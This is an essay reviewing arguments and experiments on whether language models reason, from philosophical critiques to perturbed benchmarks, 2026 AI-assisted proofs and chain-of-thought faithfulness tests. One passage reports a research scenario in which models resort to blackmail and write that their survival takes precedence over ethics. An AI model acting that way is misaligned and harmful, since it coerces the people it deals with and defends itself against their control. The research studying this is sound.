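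Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text does not rest on any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On their view, readers supply the meaning they find in the text. To extend this argument to reasoning, one would add that a system that does not understand its sentences cannot take one of them to support another.

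Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what writers believe and want because this helps to predict what they write. Training on human ratings is a further reason it might learn to represent what people want. They do not show that models learn this, but they argue that Bender and colleagues would need to rule it out, and that the training history alone is not enough to do so.

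Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that provides some direct evidence about models of the world. Researchers trained a network, built like a language model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position on the board from the network's activations, and when they altered the activations to flip a piece, its next move changed to fit the rules for the altered board. Later work suggests that the network relied on many partial and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent picture of the board. The experiment shows that training on sequences of tokens can produce a representation of what the sequences are about. Whether models trained on ordinary text represent the real world in a similar way is more controversial.

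Even if the parrot argument succeeded, it would primarily be about meaning. A person can reason well with words that mean almost nothing to her, as the example of Malament–Hogarth space-times showed. She does need to understand "if" and "no", so her case still differs from a parrot's.

### Models as Markov kernels

Højer presents a more formal argument. A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over outputs to each input. For a language model, the input is the context, up to some maximum of *L* tokens, and the output is the next token:

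κ(next token | last *L* tokens)

A process is Markov if its next state depends only on its present state. This is sometimes called being memoryless, although here the state includes everything the model can currently read. With reasoning understood as a logical and systematic process, Højer's argument is roughly this:

1. A language model is a Markov kernel that training fits to the statistics of a body of text.
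2. Neither the training objective nor the architecture enforces any law of logic.
3. So when a model's output follows a logical pattern, it is reproducing a regularity in the text.
4. Reproducing regularities is not reasoning.

Højer proposes two ways to measure how closely a kernel approximates logic. The first is to reword a problem without changing its logic and see how far the output probabilities move, measured by the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). If a model gives "42" a probability of 90% when the bakery sells rolls and 60% when it sells buns, and the rest goes to "48" each time, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. The second is to test how closely the kernel follows rules such as modus ponens. Given the premises, the probability of the conclusion should be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. A perfectly logical system would have a distance and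 a δ of zero. But Højer adds that such measurements would show only how stable the kernel is, so in his view even a perfect score would not count as reasoning.

The first premise covers too much. A pocket calculator's display depends only on the keys pressed so far, so the calculator is also a kernel, one that gives a single output a probability of 1. So is a program that only applies modus ponens. Calling a system a kernel describes which outputs go with which inputs, but not how the system computes the outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to store in a table, so the network has to compute the probabilities somehow. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that even a complete mathematical description of a model would not, on its own, explain its behaviour in a specific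 context.

Højer does not compare models with brains, but the premise does little to distinguish them. If a brain's present state and its surroundings fix the probabilities of its next state, then the brain is also a Markov process, with its memories as part of the state. Everything a model carries from one token to the next can in principle be recomputed from the text, while a person has thoughts that she hasn't expressed. This difference matters for memory and planning, but it isn't obvious why it would matter for logic.

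The second premise also applies to people. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than valid argument, and nothing guarantees that people's judgements are consistent. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant changes should not affect a rational decision, but they are famous for showing that such changes do affect people's decisions. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found that a problem's content affects models' reasoning in the ways known from human reasoning, and that models were less confident on the problems that took people longer.

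The step to the third premise is the most important. Højer concludes that language models only reproduce regularities, but this is hard to reconcile with his statement that it is unknown whether they can in principle enforce logical structure. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues that suggests language models can do more. The researchers trained a network of the same type on short programs in which one variable refers to another, such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b", and asked it for the value of the last variable. Early in training, the network used shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a procedure that follows the chain whatever the variables and values are. Nobody built this procedure in; the network learned a regularity in the data as a general rule. The contrast between statistics and logic is therefore less sharp than it would have to be for the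 argument to work.

This network was trained on one formal task, and models trained on ordinary text may be messier. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that such models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but stored knowledge can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, make an argument with only two premises:

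1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

As Gottlieb and colleagues set out the argument, ChatGPT does not think, because supposing that it does leads to a contradiction. In this argument, a rational thinker is one whose inferences are mostly correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion.

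The second premise rests on a view about what a model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang think a model would start from beliefs about the statistics of words and draw conclusions about the world. For example, it would have to go from "the word 'wet' usually follows 'it rained, so the streets are'" to the conclusion that the streets are wet. In their view, it would constantly confuse words with the things they stand for. They allow that its conclusions might also be about words. Its inferences could then be correct, but the second premise would be false, and the argument would show at most that ChatGPT doesn't think about the world.

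Word statistics can also be evidence about the world. Someone who reads in hundreds of weather reports that rain made the streets wet has good reason to expect wet streets after rain. It is also unclear why a system that learns from words should have beliefs about words rather than the world. People learn about streets from patterns of light on the retina, but their beliefs are about streets. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models plausibly have mental representations under several theories of representation. The Othello network is a simple example, since it learned from tokens but seems to represent a board.

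The first premise is a generalisation that allows for ordinary human error. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker at all.

Gottlieb and colleagues disagree. They argue that an irrational model would still be thinking, because bad inferences are still inferences. A student whose proof contains a fallacy has still made an inference, which a teacher would mark as wrong. They argue that this holds on very different accounts of inference. Boghossian's account allows for poor reasons, and on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, a mind could have a bad rule built in, such as going from "q" and "if p, then q" to "p".

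They are right about individual inferences, but this doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang, who ask when there is reason to attribute inferences at all. Suppose someone claimed that a thermostat constantly infers from the room temperature that Paris is in France, but is just very bad at inference. The sensible response would be that it infers nothing. Stoljar and Zhang can say the same about a model whose supposed premises never support its conclusions. The weaker part of their argument is the claim that a language model's premises would never support its conclusions.

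### Training as conditioning

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think, they probably only associate. Their argument depends on what can change a mental transition. Someone who vomits after eating a fish dish may feel sick whenever she smells it, and learning that the dish contained poison won't cure her. Two methods can weaken such an association. In extinction, the two things stop occurring together, as when a dog hears a bell many times without getting food. In counterconditioning, the association acquires an opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Inferences also respond to reasons. If the woman expects her street to be wet because it is raining, she will stop expecting this when someone tells her that the street has a roof.

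They argue as follows:

1. If the only direct ways to change a transition are extinction and counterconditioning, and giving reasons does not work, the transition is probably associative.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a language model's transitions.
3. So if a model has mental transitions, they are probably associative.

To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues review the ways to change a model's behavior. Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and developers continue its training on Wikipedia. "Furiously" rarely follows "sleep" there, so the link gradually weakens, much as in extinction. If raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing them, which resembles counterconditioning. Developers can also adjust the temperature, a setting that makes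 unlikely tokens more or less likely to appear. Gottlieb and colleagues do not count this as direct because, like an electrode in the brain, it targets no particular transition.

Conversation is the difficult case for this argument because it looks like giving reasons. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then asks about 4, a model can answer 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association. But they argue that a consideration can be someone's reason only if that person believes it. On their account, a model's beliefs, if it has any, lie in its weights, the numbers set during training. Conversation does not change the weights, so a model cannot come to believe what a user tells it, and the user's message cannot be its reason for anything.

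It is plausible that standing beliefs, the kind people keep while they are asleep, lie in the weights. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count the judgements a thinker is making at the moment as thoughts. When someone tells the woman about the roof, she changes her shoes because of what she now judges, even if she won't remember it tomorrow. People with severe amnesia can follow a short argument and draw its conclusion, though they may form no lasting memory of it. In a language model, activations could serve as such judgements, since they change when the user mentions the roof and affect the advice that follows. This doesn't prove that activations contain judgements, but fixed weights don't rule it out.

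A good deal also seems to depend on whether "the model" means the underlying model or one of its many running instances. Gottlieb and colleagues mention both readings and hope that nothing depends on the choice. If the model is just the weights, conversation cannot change its beliefs. But an instance in the middle of a conversation also has the text so far, and it can go from recommending boots to recommending sandals without any change to the weights.

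Gottlieb and colleagues consider a less demanding proposal, in which a message changes a model rationally by redirecting its attention. They reply that attention can be assessed as rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so we would first have to know whether the model infers. They conclude that conversation is at best no evidence either way. But their second premise makes the stronger claim that giving reasons never directly changes a model's transitions. We can't tell whether that premise is true without knowing whether conversation ever makes such a change.

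The evidence from training doesn't make up for this. Further training can change anything stored in the weights, including a general rule, so the fact that training can undo something doesn't show whether it was a rule or an association. If Wu and colleagues had gone on to train their network on programs with scrambled answers, it would presumably have lost its procedure for following variables, just as the other model lost its link between "sleep" and "furiously". Gottlieb and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that networks of this type do not bind values to variables and have trouble combining parts systematically. Those studies are more direct evidence, but Wu and colleagues' network learned to follow chains of variables, which suggests that this is not a fixed limit of the design.

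On Buckner's account of inference, one could also accept the conclusion and still say that models reason, if the models' associations respond flexibly enough to context.

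## What tests on altered problems show

Whether a model follows a general procedure or only links particular words is partly a question about behaviour. In a standard test, researchers take a problem the model can solve, change its names, numbers, wording or size without changing its logic, and check whether the model still solves it. The bakery problem, for example, can be written with letters: a bakery fills *x* trays with *y* rolls each and sells *z* of them, so *xy* − *z* remain. Researchers can then substitute any whole numbers, as long as the bakery doesn't sell more rolls than it has. A model that has only stored "42" will fail on seven trays of nine rolls, while one that multiplies and subtracts will get the answer right unless it slips. Much of the dispute about these tests is over which failures were slips and which showed that the model lacked a general procedure.

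### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. A team at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates like the one above, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. GSM8K is public, so the original questions and answers may have been in a model's training data, but the new versions are much less likely to have been. The team also made the problems harder, either by adding conditions that change the answer, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10, or by adding a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

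Some of the scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues report, in per cent correct:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models. The early reasoning model o1-preview also did well on problems with two extra conditions. But the irrelevant clause lowered every model's score. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

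Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They hypothesise that the models try to replicate steps from their training data instead of reasoning in this sense. Subtraction usually follows a phrase like "but five of them" in school problems, so a model that matches patterns would subtract. Several models did no better even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question.

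The irrelevant clause is the most telling part of the study because it adds no arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil with real understanding would not be affected by a change of names, but they tested no pupils, so it is unclear how well people would do. Schoolbooks seldom mention a number for no reason, and some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too. Still, it is hard to excuse every error this way. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90.

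The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 had a significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that it could set up the problem but not do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose results they could not explain except by learned patterns.

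A model with a non-significant result may still have been affected. With only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the test could miss a modest drop. Długosz and colleagues also left out irrelevant clauses, such as the one about the kiwis, and tested no model above 30 billion parameters. Their results undermine the general claim that changing the numbers exposes a lack of reasoning, but they don't explain why models made mistakes when irrelevant clauses were added.

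### Larger puzzles

Another way to alter a problem is to make it bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. The same short procedure works for any number of disks.

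In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others, and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some size, both kinds failed almost completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks but began to fail at about 8. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow it.

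The team's results also varied oddly between puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair version, which takes 11 moves, though it made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models' success depended on how familiar the puzzle was as well as how many steps it needed.

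Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that some answers were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. In another user's replication, a model had stopped partway and written that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

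The point about River Crossing is correct. Length limits explain less, because by Lawsen's own calculation the models failed well before they reached them. The programs are also poor evidence of reasoning, since a model could have memorised the solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise in programming textbooks. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers but kept their conclusion. They note that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They reject programs as a test for much the same reason that a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

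A rerun of two puzzles supported a different side on each. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still struggled at around 8 disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, so nobody is ever without their agent. The model had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

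Short requests don't remove the effect of small errors, since one wrong move anywhere still spoils the solution. A player who gets each move right 99.5% of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 28% of the time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop a more careful version of this idea as an alternative to the "collapse of reasoning". They suppose that a model carries out the right procedure, but with slight errors in attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The errors add up over a long task, and once the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r*, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

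1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. On a graph this would look like a collapse, although the procedure hasn't changed. The formula closely fitted most of their results across eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. It would also explain why models still collapse when the program always picks the most likely token, a finding Shojaee and colleagues use in their own defence. If the errors arise in the activations and not in the random choice of tokens, removing the randomness should not prevent them.

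Newer models fail at higher levels of difficulty than older ones, but they still fail. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 Pro reliably solved most of them up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between the first and third levels on the harder kinds. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two frontier models each solved only 3 of 100 logic-circuit problems at a depth of 127. With a tool for running code, 44 of 50 attempts succeeded on the strictest count. A person tracing such a circuit without pen and paper would hardly do better than the models did without the tool, and few would conclude that the person cannot reason.

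### People and models on the same problems

Changing a problem's content affects people's accuracy too, and believable conclusions are especially likely to mislead them. For example, the argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which could still be true if roses were animals.

The puzzle about underage drinkers is a version of the Wason selection task. In the original, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4. In the drinking version, each card represents a person in a bar, with a drink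 on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults. The logic is the same, but most people correctly check the beer drinker and the teenager.

Lampinen and colleagues (2024), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, gave both kinds of task to language models and to people, and found broadly similar effects. The models and the people may still go wrong for different reasons. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the errors from it.

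More recent evidence suggests that the two also differ a good deal. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions that at least one model had got wrong, and gave them to people who could use only pen and paper or a plain notepad. People working alone were right 90.8% of the time on the final benchmark. This figure is inflated because the team had removed every question that fewer than three of four people solved. Before that, it was 80.3%. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

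People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and best on questions about images (84%), while models did best on the first kind (98%) and worst on the second (83%). People and models answered somewhat different questions, so only the order of the scores is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects in a picture was easy for people but not for models. How easy a question is for people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model that reasons should get it right, and a model's failure on a question that people find trivial may have little to do with logic.

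### Easy questions and open problems in late 2026

Kelly and colleagues mainly studied consistency. Their benchmark has 136 questions in four versions each, with the same logic but different details. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a question only if it is right on all four tries at each of the four versions. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

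Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get sixteen tries in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular versions. In one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused hardly any trouble. This is roughly what Mirzadeh and colleagues would have predicted, since changing the wording or picture affected the results even though the logic stayed the same.

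But an AI judge classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors in perceiving an image, such as miscounting keys on a ring. On text-based mathematics and rule-following, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the strictest standard on 98% of questions. Only 8% of wrong answers closely resembled the kiwi error. In these, the model either solved the usual version of a well-known riddle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Such failures still occur, but they have become uncommon in the best models.

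Meanwhile, AI systems have started to solve problems that no person had solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that such a check shows that each step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library have since endorsed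 the proof of the classical conjecture, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody has yet read the proof in the ordinary sense. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

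In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues describe that work as AI-assisted and formally verified. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

If reasoning is a property of text, these proofs show that the systems reason, because the text they produced states valid reasoning to a stricter standard than most mathematicians work to. The proofs also rule out recall, since nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the training data could have contained. Anthropic reports that when it had earlier asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, the model failed to resolve it but produced a new result as a by-product, which would be unexpected if the answer had already been stored.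 A model could still have learned many of the individual steps from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do.

### What right and wrong answers leave open

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what a speaker knows about her language, and performance is what she says, including when she is tired or loses track of a long sentence. An error on these tests can reflect a failure of either. A model that fails the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks may lack the procedure for solving it, or it may have the procedure but lose track of the moves.

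Blaming errors on interference could easily become an excuse for any failure, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require anyone who does it to be able to say what interfered. Raju and Netrapalli meet this requirement by naming a source of noise and predicting how accuracy should fall as the task gets longer. The success of models that can run code also fits the interference explanation, because a tool that takes over the mechanical work should help a model that has set the problem up correctly. A finding from Kelly and colleagues is also consistent with it. In 42 of 132 cases where a model, usually a small one, made an error in a simple procedure on text, it had worked out the right result step by step and then written a different final answer.

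The kiwi errors are harder to explain as lapses. The problem is short, the arithmetic is easy, and the added clause makes no calculation longer. The mistake was in choosing what to calculate, and Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation still seems better than noise for the models of 2024. This doesn't show that those models never reasoned, since someone who fails Wason's card task may still reason well about the version set in a bar.

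Correct answers can also mislead, because a system may produce them without the competence they suggest. In the extreme case, Block imagines a machine that looks up every reply in a table. It would pass any test on altered problems if its programmers had thought of every version and entered the right answers. Block therefore attributes the intelligence in its replies to the programmers. But no programmer could have entered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none had been found. A table of every possible text would contain one, but someone would still have to pick it out. Block's machine shows that behaviour alone cannot logically guarantee any particular internal process, but it is not a serious explanation of the 2026 proofs.

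A more realistic possibility is that the system guessed and checked. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a system can make a great many faulty attempts and still end up with a valid proof. But the system's guesses must have been good, because blind guessing would not have found this proof. Ten options at each of 100 steps give 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and this proof has far more than 100 steps.

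The proof doesn't show what made them good. The model may have applied general rules to the structure of the problem, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require of an inference. Or it may have used something closer to the skill of Buckner's lioness, a trained sense that a position resembles others in which a certain move worked. Buckner would count the second process as inference, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not. Either process could produce the same 17 million lines, so to tell them apart researchers have to alter the steps a model writes or the activations behind those steps.

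## Whether the written steps produce the answer

In the bakery problem, the steps "six times eight is 48" and "48 minus six is 42" could be related to the answer in three ways. The model may use the steps to compute the answer, getting 42 by reading back the 48 it has just written. It may instead do a computation in its activations that it would have done without the steps, which describe only part of it. Or it may have settled on 42 before writing anything, and written the steps only to justify that choice. A reader can't tell which happened from the text, so researchers alter the text to see whether the answer changes, or read the activations to see when the answer appears there.

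### How writing extends a computation

Written steps can carry a computation forward because each new token gives the model another pass through its fixed number of layers. In a model with 32 layers, the output of layer 32 can't return to layer 1 within a single pass. But the program feeds each new token back into layer 1, so a result from the top layer can become an input to the next pass. By the eleventh written token, the model may have computed 352 layers in sequence.

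*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites theoretical work that supports this explanation. But a model may also write steps it doesn't need. The bakery problem takes one multiplication and one subtraction, and a model may well be able to do both in a single pass.

### Removing and replacing the steps

The simplest test is to remove the steps. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, making models answer early or deleting some of their steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar test on five small chatbots. The chatbots did four tasks, each with two possible answers. They judged whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social act is acceptable, and whether a sentence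 about sport is plausible. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its steps with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer usually didn't depend on the steps. That is probably right for most of the questions, but the figure may understate how much the steps matter. With only two options, a model that had to guess without its steps would still give the same answer half of the time. If the steps were essential for 40% of the questions, removing them would change only 20% of the answers.

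The team also rewrote the steps to imply the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, every model then changed its answer more than half the time, even though written steps had barely improved average accuracy on that task. So a model can reach an answer without written steps and still change it when given steps that imply a different one.

Steps written by another model have a similar effect. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five reasoning models one another's steps for 100 medical calculations, after a separate model had deleted any statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B's own steps did not help it on this test, since it was right 45% of the time without steps and 43% with them, but its accuracy fell to 24% with the steps of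 a much weaker model. The weaker model improved from 14% with its own steps to 34% with those of QwQ-32B.

### Rerunning the model from a single sentence

Experiments that rely on handwritten errors may underestimate how much the written steps matter, because models tend to ignore or correct text that they would not have written themselves. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a scenario in which models often resort to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the trace that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by people or taken from other traces had almost no effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. When the researchers instead let the model generate many possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely.

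Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid handwritten text altogether. They took a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they saved one correct and one incorrect trace, which averaged 144 sentences. Then, for each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, and kept those reruns from before it in which the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. The importance of the sentence is the divergence between the two sets of answers:

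importance = Σ p(answer without the sentence) × log [p(answer without) / p(answer with)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time after the sentence and 40% of the time after a different one, and all its errors are the same wrong answer. The importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence makes no difference, it is zero.

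Sentences that set out a plan, express uncertainty or go back on an earlier step mattered most by this measure, and calculations mattered less. An older method, in which researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer, gives the opposite ranking, with calculations having the largest effect. The results are compatible because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already inevitable once the model has chosen a plan. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A sentence that raises this point would change the answer, while the addition that follows it would be predictable.

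This is good evidence that some steps help produce the answer, at least on problems where the model's answer varies between attempts. Bogdan and colleagues chose such problems deliberately, because no sentence can have much effect by this measure if the model always gives the same answer.

The method can also identify sentences that contribute very little. In the blackmail scenario, some traces contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues reran the model until such content was gone from the trace and did not return, which took only about one to four attempts. The decision hardly changed. These sentences scored between 0.001 and 0.003 for importance, well below the sentences that planned the blackmail. The sentences that read most like a motive therefore did not drive the decision, although something similar in the activations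 still could have.

### Filler instead of steps

If steps help only because they give the model more passes, meaningless text might work as well. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that such text helps a little. Some of the questions require a model to recall two numbers and add them. With 50 dots between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3 improved from 21.1% to 24.1%, and with 50 counting tokens, Kimi K2 improved from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because its activations can't draw on the question that follows.

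Unlike "48", dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no result from the top layer back to the bottom. They only give the model extra positions where it can compute in parallel, and the answer can draw on the activations at those positions. The improvements are evidence of computation that doesn't appear in the text, but not of long serial computation.

The benefits of filler also vary. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and science, mostly in smaller models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised a large model's accuracy on four-digit multiplication by 1.5 points, while filler made of animal or fruit names reduced it to almost zero. With the names, the model wrote at length instead of giving a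 short answer. Filler can evidently change what kind of text a model writes, as well as give it room to compute.

Developers have also trained models to feed vectors back to themselves instead of words, which allows serial computation without text. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a small network that produces six such vectors before it answers. Its task was to work through a list of numbers, at each step multiplying the running result by the next number, adding one, and keeping the remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16, the answer. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate results from the vectors on problems with two or three steps. When they blocked the answer position's access to the vectors and the markers around them, accuracy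 on two-step problems fell to 3.8%.

With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two results were readable. Dividing by 50 makes shortcuts possible, because many different running results lead to the same remainder and the network can discard the earlier steps. When the team divided by a prime number instead, different running results led to the same remainder much less often, accuracy fell, and fewer intermediate results were readable. The network had only three layers, so larger models may do better, but the experiment shows that training a model to reason without words doesn't guarantee that it will reason step by step.

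### Traces from the wrong maze

The most striking evidence against reading the steps as reasoning comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, using traces from a standard search procedure called A*. At each step, A* explores the cell with the lowest score, which is the number of steps taken to reach the cell plus the distance left to the goal if there were no walls. Unlike ordinary prose, such a trace is either valid or invalid, and a program can check which.

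One network was trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. Another was trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze was paired with a trace from a different maze. A third was trained without traces. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each network found a legal path.

| Training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with open spaces |
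|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

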